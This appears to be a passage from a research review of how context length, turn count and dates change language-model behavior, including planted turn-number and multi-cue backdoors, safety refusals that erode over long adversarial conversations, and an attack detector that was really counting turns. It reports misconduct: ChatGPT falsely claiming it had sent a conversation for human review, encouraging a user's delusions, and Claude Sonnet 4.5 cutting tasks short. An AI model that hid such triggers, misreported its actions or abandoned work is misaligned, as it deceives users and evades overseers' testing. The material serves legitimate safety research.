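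The safety ratio also counts an answer as safe when the model fails to put the fragments together and so cannot fulfill the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score may have improved with length simply because the model assembled fewer of the requests. The same bias makes the declines in other models' scores more convincing, since any loss of ability would have raised those scores.

To test directly whether models could reconstruct fragmented requests, Fu and colleagues broke up harmless requests in the same way. At 64,000 tokens, the small open model GPT-oss-20b reconstructed at least 95% of them. Its safety ratio on the matching harmful requests was between 40% and 53%, down from about 90% for the fragments alone. The model could still reconstruct the requests but often failed to refuse the harmful ones.

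More reasoning before the answer restored much of the lost caution. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b had a safety ratio of 12% on its lowest reasoning setting and 63% on its highest. With the fragments alone, the same change raised the ratio from 72% to 92%. The researchers also read the reasoning of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. In 72.7% of cases on the lowest setting, it had combined the fragments without identifying the result as harmful. They suggest that the model must split a limited amount of reasoning between reconstructing the aim and judging it, which would explain why a higher setting helps most when the text is long.

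### Cutting work short because the window seems full

Text length is what varied in the studies above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to something else, the amount of space it believed it had left. (To say that a model believes something about its window is shorthand for what its words and choices imply.)

When the model came out in September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* presented its ability to track its remaining context as an advantage for long tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software puts the total budget of 200,000 tokens in the system prompt and updates the running count after each tool call.

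Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, found that Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently as it approached its context limit. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model began summarizing its work and making quicker decisions, and sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished although plenty of space remained. It also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving estimates that were very precise but wrong. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". In *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, Marcu (2025) wrote that the model's new behaviors forced the company to rethink how it built Devin.

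The company's remedy was to switch on a version of the model with a window of one million tokens while still limiting actual use to 200,000. The model then behaved normally. Let L be the actual length of the input and W the size of the window that the model takes itself to have. Cognition's observation was that

P(early wrap-up | L, W = 200,000) > P(early wrap-up | L, W = 1,000,000),

over the same range of L. The amount of text the model had to process was no smaller than before, so the believed budget, and not the true length, caused the early finish. If the stated budget followed the larger window, as the documentation implies, the decisive change may have been one number in the system prompt. This was an observation by engineers during product development and not a controlled experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

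Anthropic's engineers reported related behavior while building an agent for long programming jobs. Summarizing the earlier part of the conversation was not enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working well, because the model could still tend to finish early afterward. The engineers had to clear the context window completely and pass written notes to a fresh agent. Summarizing shortens the input, so this too suggests that actual length was not the main factor.

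### How newer models respond to a stated budget

Anthropic's engineers found that the behavior had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5, so they stopped clearing the context window. Newer Claude models do not receive the automatic countdown, but developers can still add one to their own software. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to a 2026 model, warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally trims its work or suggests starting a new session, most often when it sees a count of remaining tokens. The guide advises developers to hide such counts or, if they can't, to tell the model that it has plenty of space.

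A model that isn't shown its token count has to estimate it. *Context Language Models* (2026) gave three models prompts of varying length, asked for the number of tokens, and found that GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate the length of its input. Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite error. It underestimated the space remaining and so acted as though the window was fuller than it was. Including token counts in the text improved the estimates, especially when the counts appeared close to the question. Developers therefore have to choose between a model that misjudges its space and one that may react badly to being shown the count.

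*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were current in November 2026. The researchers imposed budgets of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, displayed the share already used, and warned the models near the limit. The models could make room by compacting, or summarizing, part of the history.

With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly acknowledged the warning and gave its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted the history and carried on. Opus stopped with only about 6% of its million-token window in use. This was not irrational, because the software enforced the limit. Opus could also compact its history and continue, but it did so in only 4% of tasks across all budgets. At small budgets, it scored lower than it did when the software summarized its history automatically.

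The wording of the instructions also changed when models compacted. Devoto and colleagues normally told the models to consider compacting only once 85% of the budget was used. Without that sentence, Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget instead of about 84%. DeepSeek's first compaction moved from 83% to 40% of a 256,000-token budget, and Opus, which had almost never compacted, began at 16% of a 128,000-token one. When they started early, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower than with automatic summarizing at budgets of 128,000 tokens and above. The main test has only 90 questions, so the drop in accuracy is less certain than the shift in timing.

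### Loss of ability or a trigger?

Context rot, which affects refusals along with everything else, could explain some of these changes without a hidden trigger. This explanation is persuasive for Grok 4 Fast, which failed at harmless tasks over the same range, and plausible for Haiku's trouble with plain text at 128,000 tokens. It does not explain why Haiku stopped judging statements while it could still find facts, or why GPT-oss-20b reconstructed harmless procedures almost perfectly but failed to refuse harmful ones. It accounts least well for Sonnet 4.5's behavior, which changed with the size of the window even though the limit on actual use stayed the same.

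In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many failures were "anxiety-driven", meaning the model gave up and claimed that it lacked the resources, and how many were "capability-driven", meaning it tried and got the answer wrong. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. All the puzzles fit within the models' token limits. Anxiety-driven failures made up 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, but only 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

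The figure for Sonnet 4.5 may be low because each puzzle began with a nearly empty window, whereas Cognition saw the behavior near the limit. Across all six models, estimates of token use were 24% too high when answers expressed worry about space and 19% too low when they didn't.

A model's stated reason for giving up may not be the real one, since a model that cannot solve a 12-disk puzzle might also write that the solution is too long. The training experiment in the same study is better evidence. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a model further on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no complaints about space. This cut the behavior by more than half and improved accuracy more than training on all correct solutions did. Both sets of examples taught the model to solve the puzzle, so the extra gain probably came from reducing its tendency to give up.

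Both explanations can hold for the same model, and the definition of a non-content trigger covers both because it does not depend on the cause. If a support chatbot gives a customer a wrong answer after 64,000 tokens of order history, the customer is affected in the same way whether or not the cause was lost ability. The company's short tests would have missed the problem in either case.

The right fix depends on the cause. If a model finishes early because of a countdown, the developer can remove the countdown or state a larger budget. If the model can no longer use the text in its context, those changes will not help, and the developer has to shorten the input or use a more capable model.

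Wen and colleagues proposed looking for planted triggers by varying the context length. That test would also flag Grok's collapse between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although there is no sign that anyone tampered with the model. Adding an easy, unrelated task at the same length would help tell the two cases apart, since Grok failed those tasks too.

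## Planted behavior that starts at a chosen turn

Some triggers depend on the turn number, so varying the length of a single message cannot reveal them. Lu and colleagues planted such a trigger in four small open models, which output a fixed sentence from the ninth turn onward, whatever the user wrote. Other researchers have planted triggers that depend on what came up earlier in the conversation.

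### How a model can keep count

A model can tell which turn it is by counting role labels, since the chat template adds one with every user message.

Small models often fail when asked to count repetitions, but *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) found that they can still have the right count internally. Venkatesh gave five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters a list of ten identical words and asked how many there were. Three got it wrong, including Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 8. A simple probe could read the true count from that model's internal activity almost perfectly, from the first layer onward. Late in the network, a single block replaced the correct count with the wrong answer.

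The probes covered 3 to 15 repetitions, roughly the range of turn numbers in Lu's experiments. The comparison is loose, because the repeated words were next to each other, while whole messages separate the role labels in a chat. Still, the comparison suggests that asking a model for the turn number is a poor test for a turn trigger, because the model could give the wrong number and still represent the right one internally.

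### Eight normal turns, then a fixed reply

Lu and colleagues write the condition as a function of the turn number t alone:

g(t) = 1 if t is in T, and 0 otherwise,

where T is the set of turns on which the planted behavior should appear. In the main experiment, T contained every turn from the ninth on. The researchers also tried periodic triggers, for example on every third turn. The planted reply was a sentence announcing that the model had a backdoor. A real attacker would hardly choose it, but a program can score it by exact match.

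The test conversations had 2 to 15 turns, with 100 conversations of each length. The clean rate in the table is the share of replies before turn nine in which the planted sentence did not appear. The last two columns come from ShareGPT and ChatAlpaca, two collections of conversations that the researchers had not used in training:

| Model | Activation rate | Clean rate | Activation rate, unseen collections | Clean rate, unseen collections |
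|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.04% | 99.89% | 88.52% | 98.67% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.64% | 99.99% | 92.10% | 99.12% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.29% | 99.96% | 92.33% | 98.23% |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B distilled version) | 99.43% | 99.99% | 93.97% | 99.77% |
| Average | 98.10% | 99.96% | 91.73% | 98.95% |

The researchers' source consisted mostly of short dialogues, so they joined several together to make long conversations. A model trained on these might have learned to count the joins, where the topic shifts, instead of the turns. The results on the unseen collections make this unlikely, because activation fell by only about six points even though those collections differ in topic, style and length.

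The trigger was less precise on unfamiliar conversations. The clean rate there was 98.95%, so roughly one early reply in 95 was the planted sentence. If these errors were independent and evenly spread, about 8% of unfamiliar conversations would contain one within the first eight turns, compared with about 0.3% of familiar ones. A tester might therefore notice the planted sentence by chance before turn nine.

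The clean rate also doesn't measure the quality of the early replies. On a multiple-choice knowledge exam, no model's score changed by more than 2.3 percentage points. Scores changed more on a benchmark of conversation quality, where Qwen's fell by 0.95 points to 7.00.

### Separating the turn number from the length

In most conversations the ninth turn is also longer than the eighth, so the results so far would fit a length trigger as well. Lu and colleagues separated the two on the DeepSeek model. They built inputs that ended at turn nine after short, medium or long histories, and others that ended at turn eight after a long history:

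| Turn | History | Average input length (tokens) | Activation rate | Clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Short | 1,842 | 96.90% | 99.98% |
| 9 | Medium | 2,975 | 98.60% | 99.88% |
| 9 | Long | 3,885 | 97.00% | 99.86% |
| 8 | Long | 3,842 | – | 99.84% |

The model behaved normally on the long inputs at turn eight but produced the planted sentence 97% of the time on the long inputs at turn nine, although the two sets differed by only 43 tokens on average. The short inputs at turn nine also set off the behavior, with less than half as many tokens as the long inputs at turn eight. A length threshold like the ones Wen and colleagues planted would have produced the opposite pattern.

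This is good evidence that the turn number controls the behavior, but it comes from one of the four models. The behavior might also require a minimum length, since even the short inputs averaged about 200 tokens per turn. Testing a conversation of nine one-line exchanges would show whether the turn number is enough on its own.

The trigger presumably depends on the number of turns in the model's input, which can be smaller than the number the customer remembers. If the software summarizes the first fifteen turns into one block of text, the role labels for those turns disappear. A trigger set for turn nine might then stop firing and start again several turns later. Lu and colleagues did not test this.

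### Which part of the template the model uses

ONION, a filter that deletes suspicious words, left activation above 95% in all four models, and translating the messages into another language and back left it above 94%. Further training on clean data lowered activation to 70.64% in Mistral but barely changed it in the other three.

Lu and colleagues then replaced each model's own role labels with the generic "User:" and "Response:" and kept the rest of the template. Activation was still 86.18% for Llama and about 98% or higher for the other three. The models can evidently identify the turn from the remaining separators and message positions, without depending on one particular label.

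A complete rewrite had much more effect. It changed the labels, separators, message boundaries and token positions, but kept the words of the conversation and their order. On rewritten inputs, activation averaged 4.6%. (The overall figures for this test, between 39% and 46%, are higher because the researchers left 40% of the inputs in the original format.)

The rewrite also nearly disabled the models. When the researchers applied it to every input, scores on the knowledge exam fell by 45.9% for the tampered models and 47.4% for clean ones. Averaged over the four models, the tampered ones would then get about 32% of the answers right, compared with 25% for guessing. Clean models lost about as much, so the tampering did not cause the drop. Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models* warns developers that a model given the wrong format will perform much worse than it should.

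Lu and colleagues conclude that the trigger depends on the original format and that rewriting that format is not a practical defense. The conclusion about defense is sound. The conclusion about the trigger is plausible but less certain, because a model that can barely answer multiple-choice questions might fail to produce the planted sentence for other reasons. Testing a format that removes the turn cues without lowering a clean model's scores would show whether the trigger depends on the original format.

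### Answers that only become thinner

Lu and colleagues also trained versions of the models that stay on topic but answer in a single sentence from the ninth turn on. These replies would alarm users less than a sentence about a backdoor. In one example, the user asked about an apartment listing. The clean model gave the apartment's size, mentioned its three bedrooms and two bathrooms, and said that having no stairs made it accessible. The tampered model mentioned the size, the ocean front and the absence of stairs, but left out the rooms.

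GPT-4 graded the replies on a 10-point scale. Before turn nine, each tampered model scored within about 0.4 points of its clean version. From turn nine, the tampered models scored between 4.6 and 5.1, which was 3.0 to 3.3 points below the clean version for three of them and 1.9 points below for DeepSeek. The later drop, which Lu and colleagues call moderate, is about 40% of the clean score for three of the models. Some of it may be due to GPT-4 scoring longer answers higher.

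This variant is harder to notice because each reply is relevant and acceptable on its own. There is no fixed string to search for, which is also why the researchers could not compute an activation rate. A customer who gets a one-line answer to a ninth question about a parcel has no fuller answer to compare it with. If the company noticed the change, it could attribute it to context rot, the decline in ordinary models' performance as their context fills. The best clue would be how suddenly the replies change. Average reply length across many conversations would drop sharply between turns eight and nine, whereas context rot should cause a gradual decline.

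### Conditions spread over several messages

A trigger can also combine the turn number with another condition. When Lu and colleagues required both the ninth turn and the string "cf" in the user's message, the four models showed the planted behavior in 95.64% to 98.71% of the cases that met both requirements and almost never otherwise. Testing either requirement alone would not reveal the behavior, and the same is true of the trigger that Wen and colleagues built from a length and the same string.

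Earlier work used triggers that depended on several turns of a conversation, but not on the turn number. In the simplest form, the same cue has to recur. *Multi-Turn Hidden Backdoor in Large Language Model-powered Chatbot Models*, by Chen, Ivanov and colleagues, reports activation rates of at least 96% on four chatbot models, all now old, when every user message contained a small cue such as "thx" or "??".

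Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, required two different cues in two different messages. They took the idea from secret sharing, a method in cryptography that splits a message into pieces so that k pieces reveal it and k − 1 reveal nothing. The planted behavior was to refuse a harmless request. The cues were either two nonsense strings or two first names in front of the user's messages. One version of Mistral 7B gave these activation rates:

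| Cues in the conversation | Nonsense strings | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Both, in the trained order | 99.05% | 97.58% |
| First cue only | 3.03% | 10.99% |
| Second cue only | 0.87% | 0.78% |
| Both, in reverse order | 69.78% | 98.44% |
| Both, with one turn between them | 67.88% | 54.37% |
| First cue twice, second cue absent | 18.87% | 0.17% |

The model had learned the combination of cues more than their order, and a single intervening turn weakened the effect considerably. The last row shows the results when the first cue appeared twice. With names, this did almost nothing, so the model was distinguishing one name from the other. With nonsense strings, the model sometimes responded to the repetition alone, and another version of the model did so 73.77% of the time. That version had partly learned to count cues instead of identifying them, although the researchers had trained it to recognize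 a pair.

The method was less precise on Llama 3 8B. In one version, either nonsense string alone triggered the refusal in about 38% of cases. The model also refused about 36% of harmless requests that contained no cue, so any ordinary test would have exposed the planted behavior.

*Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) used pairs of topics as triggers. When a user discussed banks and later asked a harmful question about robbery, the tampered Vicuna-7B answered it in 93% of cases, against 3% for a clean model. When both topics were harmful, robbery and drugs, the rates were 94% and 12%. When only one harmful topic came up, the tampered model gave a safe reply 96% of the time. Further safety training lowered the 93% and 94% rates only to 71% and 72%. Each rate comes from 100 test conversations, so differences of a few points mean little.

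This trigger depends on topics, which are content, so it falls just outside the definition of a non-content trigger. Asking the harmful question in a fresh conversation still won't reveal it.

The cue can be an ordinary word in the model's own previous reply, as in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). A filter that reads only user messages would miss it. The experiments covered only two-turn conversations.

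### A count that runs across conversations

All these conditions depend on text that is still in the model's context. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead built a trigger that activates only after the model has processed a cue many times in separate inputs. As an illustration, they describe a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers about a certain stock thousands of times and then, on a day that suits the attacker, tells everyone to buy it.

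The experiments used BERT, an older model that classifies text and does not hold conversations. The threshold was 500 occurrences of the cue. Before the threshold, the planted label almost never appeared, apart from a few cases between 400 and 500 occurrences. Afterward, the activation rate was between 98.7% and 100% on four datasets.

The count is stored in code that the researchers added to the model, outside the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the result does not show that a language model can learn to wait in this way. A chatbot's weights stay the same while people use it, and it keeps no memory between conversations, so the surrounding software would have to keep such a count.

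Finding this kind of trigger therefore partly requires inspecting the software that comes with a model. Ding and colleagues accept that careful manual inspection might reveal the added code. Testing by behavior alone would be laborious because the count returns to zero whenever someone reloads the model, so a tester who reloads it after every hundred inputs would never reach the threshold.

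## How ordinary chatbots change over long conversations

Lu and colleagues trained their models to change at the ninth turn. Ordinary chatbots also change over long conversations, although nobody trained them to, and two of the companies that run them have publicly acknowledged it.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI did about it

In February 2023, soon after opening a preview of its Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited each conversation to 5 turns and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* says the company did this because very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Microsoft also reported that most users found their answer within 5 turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. At the limit, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft later raised the cap in steps, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats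 per session and 150 per day* reports the increase from 10 turns per session to 15.

The cap limited the number of turns, the amount of text and the chatbot's exposure to its own earlier replies at the same time. So even if it stopped the strange and sometimes rude replies that had prompted it, no one could tell from that which of the three had caused them.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes a similar problem with safety. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards.

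Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI had also begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further change, "safety summaries". ChatGPT can use these short notes about earlier warning signs in later conversations with the same person. In internal tests of long single conversations, the company's updates improved safe responses by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain.

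Microsoft addressed the problem by erasing the conversation history, whereas OpenAI now carries part of it forward. In OpenAI's tests, earlier messages change what a later request means. A question about medication doses calls for more caution after an hour of despairing messages than in a new conversation, so giving the same response in both cases would be unsafe.

### What transcripts of harmful conversations can show

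Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed more than a million words of ChatGPT transcripts from one user, Allan Brooks, with his permission, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical internet vulnerabilities and that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT claimed to have sent the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this.

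The transcripts show that such failures occur in real use and can go on for weeks, but not that the length of the conversation caused them. ChatGPT might have made the same false promise in the first reply of a new conversation, and a single message would have been enough to check. The transcripts may also be unrepresentative, because journalists and researchers rarely see month-long conversations that went well.

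In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection with similar limits, made up of 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. They used a language model to label the content of each message, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and then estimated how long the conversation continued afterward. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Claims of sentience were also associated with longer conversations.

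Safeguards may weaken as a conversation grows, or a chatbot that declares its love may keep the user talking, in which case the behavior causes the length. Moore and colleagues consider both possible. They cannot distinguish the two explanations using their logs, because nobody assigned some users to short conversations and others to long ones.

### A persistent user over 51 replies

Controlled experiments avoid this problem by fixing each conversation's length in advance. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (September 2026), Salmani and Lewis measured how three open models respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. A second copy of the same model played the user. Each conversation opened with a request either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for dangerous information about building weapons. A separate model, Llama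 Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

The researchers counted each message as one step of "depth", starting with the opening request at depth 0. The model's replies are therefore at odd depths, with its sixth reply at depth 11 and its fifty-first at depth 101.

For short conversations, they generated two versions of every message, then two responses to each of those, and so on to depth 11. This produced a tree of 2,048 conversations, and they built ten such trees for each model and request. For long conversations, where a full tree would be impossibly large, they followed 2,500 single paths per model and request to depth 101. The table gives the share of replies that Llama Guard labeled safe:

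| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | 51st reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety began to fall around depth 3 or 4, about the second reply, and then declined more gradually. In one tree for the Llama model and the medical request, safety was roughly 45% by depth 11, close to the ten-tree average of 43%.

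The first-reply figures are uncertain because each tree contains only two first replies. Ten trees therefore provide 20, and a perfect score on 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%. This uncertainty is much too small to explain the later drop. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only two requests, so it shows that such a decline can happen but doesn't estimate how common it is.

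The judge may also contribute to the decline. If Llama Guard reads the whole conversation, it may rate the same reply more harshly after fifty hostile messages than after one. Salmani and Lewis compared scoring with and without the context as an initial check, but they left human ratings and other automated judges to future work.

The wording of the user's latest message alone is unlikely to explain the decline. To check whether the simulated user had become more aggressive, Salmani and Lewis had Llama Guard label the user's messages as well. The share of safe user messages generally rose, and stayed near or above 50% after depth 30 to 40, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. The researchers suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions, which remain in the context, make further concessions more likely.

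The researchers write that the result does not show accumulated context to be the sole cause, because a message that Llama Guard classifies as harmless can still pursue the original aim indirectly. They also do not attribute the decline to length alone, since the number of turns, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all accumulated together.

### A detector that was counting turns

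Conversation length can also mislead a program that tries to detect attacks. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether an attack would succeed by analyzing the path a conversation takes, without looking for harmful content. They generated 7,525 automated multi-turn attacks on four models, and 69.6% succeeded. They converted every message into a vector (a list of numbers representing the text) and treated the conversation as a path from one vector to the next. They then gave a simple classifier features of the path, such as its total length and how directly it led from the first message to the last.

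The classifier had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.991. But each attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the 8-turn limit, so the classifier could get nearly all the answers right by counting turns. Removing the turn count from its inputs made no difference, because the total length of the path grows with every turn and provided the same information.

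To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to six. The AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. Using a simplified statistical model, they estimate that length accounted for about 95% of the original classifier's ability to separate the two groups.

With only the first two turns, the classifier still did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.61. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, scored 0.57 on all six turns and did no better than chance on the first four. When the new classifier saw all six turns, about three in ten of the conversations it flagged as successful attacks really were, compared with about two in ten of all conversations in the sample. A company relying on it would still get many false alarms.

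The filtering also removed most of the successful attacks. Only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 had lasted six turns, so the remaining signal describes slow successes and may not apply to quick ones. The classifier also only had to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones, while a monitor for a real chatbot would need to distinguish attacks from ordinary conversations.

Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal conversation lengths. The rule for ending conversations can affect when unsafe replies seem to occur, even if the models behave the same way. Short conversations were the unsafe ones in Ozmen and Majumdar's experiment, which ended each conversation at the first success, whereas Salmani and Lewis continued to a fixed depth whatever the model said and found that late replies were the unsafe ones.

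### Four explanations for the same decline

If a chatbot refuses a request at turn 1 and grants it at turn 20, the turn count itself could be the cause. The planted triggers show that a model can learn to respond to turn count, but not that ordinary training teaches it to. The chatbot may instead have given a partial answer at turn 6, and since models are trained to continue text, its later replies tend to match what it has already said. Repeated requests might also make the chatbot more accommodating even when it has conceded nothing. Finally, the system prompt might lose influence as it becomes a smaller part of the context, an effect called dilution. Neutral padding raises refusals in some models and lowers them in others, which suggests that the quantity of text alone can have some effect.

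A smooth decline doesn't point to the turn count. Imagine a model that pays no attention to turn number. After a safe reply, it has a 16% chance of giving an unsafe one next, and after an unsafe reply, a 6% chance of returning to safe ones. If sₙ is the share of safe replies at reply n, then

sₙ₊₁ = 0.84 sₙ + 0.06 (1 − sₙ).

Starting from 90%, the share falls to 45% at the sixth reply and 27% at the fifty-first. GPT-OSS-20B's rates on the medical request were 90%, 46% and 28%. The two chances were chosen to produce this match, so it isn't evidence for the model, but it shows that concessions alone could create such a curve. With these constant chances, safety would level off by about the twentieth reply, whereas Salmani and Lewis describe a further decline near the end of their long conversations.

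Separating the explanations requires changing one part of the history at a time and then making the same final request. The table shows whether safety should stay low or recover to its first-turn level if only one explanation is true:

| Change to the history before the final request | Turn count | Earlier concessions | User persistence | Dilution of the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it with harmless, unrelated exchanges of the same number and length | Stays low | Recovers | Recovers | Stays low |
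| Replace only the model's concessions with refusals of the same length | Stays low | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low |
| Put the whole history into one message as a transcript | Recovers | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low |
| Repeat the system prompt just before the request | Stays low | Stays low | Stays low | Recovers |

Each explanation predicts a different column of results, although real results would probably be less tidy. Several causes may act together, in which case safety would recover only partly. Some of the changes have side effects. In a transcript, the model's earlier replies become text supplied by the user, and the model may be less likely to continue in the same way. Repeating the system prompt may help whatever the cause, because it acts as a reminder.

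Salmani and Lewis left tests of these substitutions to future work. The closest result is from Li and colleagues, who replaced a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and saw a modest improvement on ordinary tasks. This suggests that a model's own earlier replies can slightly reduce its performance, but refusing a persistent user is a different kind of task.

### A formula for when a chatbot tips

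Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have proposed a formula that predicts when a model will shift from good output to bad. The formula depends on the content of the conversation and has no term for the turn number. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) presented an early version and attributed the shift to attention spreading too thin. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) describes the shift as a competition between two kinds of output. The journal *Patterns* has since published the work, according to Europa Press's *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

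The formula represents the user's question, a typical good answer and a typical bad answer as vectors A, B and D. The dot product of two vectors, written A · B, is larger when they are longer and point in more similar directions. The model favors the answer whose vector has the larger dot product with the current conversation. If A · D is greater than A · B, it gives the bad answer immediately.

Otherwise it starts with a good answer, which becomes part of the conversation and pulls the conversation's vector toward B. Usually that makes another good answer more likely. But if B · D is greater than B · B, which can happen when D is a longer vector pointing in a similar direction, each good answer brings the model closer to a bad one. The number of good outputs before the shift is

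n* = Σ (Pᵢ · B − Pᵢ · D) exp(Pᵢ · B / T) ÷ [(B · D − B · B) exp(B · B / T)],

rounded up, where each Pᵢ is one part of the conversation so far and T is a constant set by the model's design.

Johnson and Huo illustrate this with A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0), D = (0.9, 0.5) and T = 1, in a conversation that contains the question twice and some other content, C, twice. If C = (0.2, 0.2), which leans toward the bad answer, the formula gives 0.14, so the shift comes after one good output. If C = (−0.2, −0.2), it gives 3.34, so the shift comes after four. The two conversations have the same number of parts and differ only in C.

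The tests so far are modest. Johnson and Huo asked six small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the bad answer would come immediately or later (or never) in 16 of 18 cases, three more than always guessing "immediately" would have. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a model with 12 billion parameters and reported 19 correct out of 21. They compared this with a coin toss, which is easier to beat than always guessing "immediately".

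The researchers also give the method a little help: the model writes one token of its answer, and they add that token to the question before applying the formula. Negation is also a problem for the method, because "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with the bad answer and so has a similar vector.

The formula would be harder to apply to a commercial chatbot, because someone has to choose example phrases for good and bad answers in advance and the calculation requires access to the model's internal activity. For such chatbots, Johnson and Huo rely mainly on published reports of harmful replies, and they consider the general features of these replies consistent with the formula. They acknowledge that safety training can prevent the shift for particular questions. Huo and Johnson (2026) add in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* that parts of the network other than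 attention may change when the shift happens.

In their largest test, Johnson and Huo looked for what predicted a problematic reply among 207,443 chatbot replies from the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues had collected. The share of earlier content that was problematic had an odds ratio of 4.73, meaning that each unit of increase multiplied the odds of a problematic reply by 4.73. A problematic user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.70. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.17, which is compatible with no effect. They conclude that their results rule out an explanation based on length or fatigue.

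That conclusion is too strong. A longer conversation may give a chatbot more chances to produce problematic content, which then leads to more. In that case length does have an effect, but controlling for earlier content hides it. A steady topic could also produce the same ranking. If a conversation is about a delusion throughout, the average of many messages indicates the topic better than the latest message does, so it predicts the next reply better. The test also used labels on the messages instead of vectors, so it is stronger evidence for the general idea that bad content tends to persist than for the formula.

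*DelusionEval*, which replayed chat logs to several models, still found more delusional behavior in longer conversations after a similar adjustment for earlier content. The two analyses therefore disagree about whether length matters after that adjustment. However, *DelusionEval* measured newly generated replies, while the other analysis studied the original ones. Neither varied the number of turns while keeping the content the same.

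## Dates and elapsed time

Unlike context length and turn number, the date is available to a model only if something supplies it. Some models treat even a correct date as fictional or give advice that ignores it.

### Where a model gets the date

A model usually gets the date from its system prompt. Developers can write it there, but software often adds it without their asking. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined the chat templates of six open models and found that all six insert a date, five by reading the computer's clock. The sixth, Llama 3.1's, gives 26 July 2024 unless someone sets another date, so a model running today may receive a date more than two years old. Companies that host models can also add the date. When Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, sent Qwen3 an empty system prompt through the service OpenRouter, the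 model gave the correct date, although its template contains none.

An agent can also call a clock tool, and messaging software can stamp each message with the time. A news article in the input shows that the current date is no earlier than the article's date.

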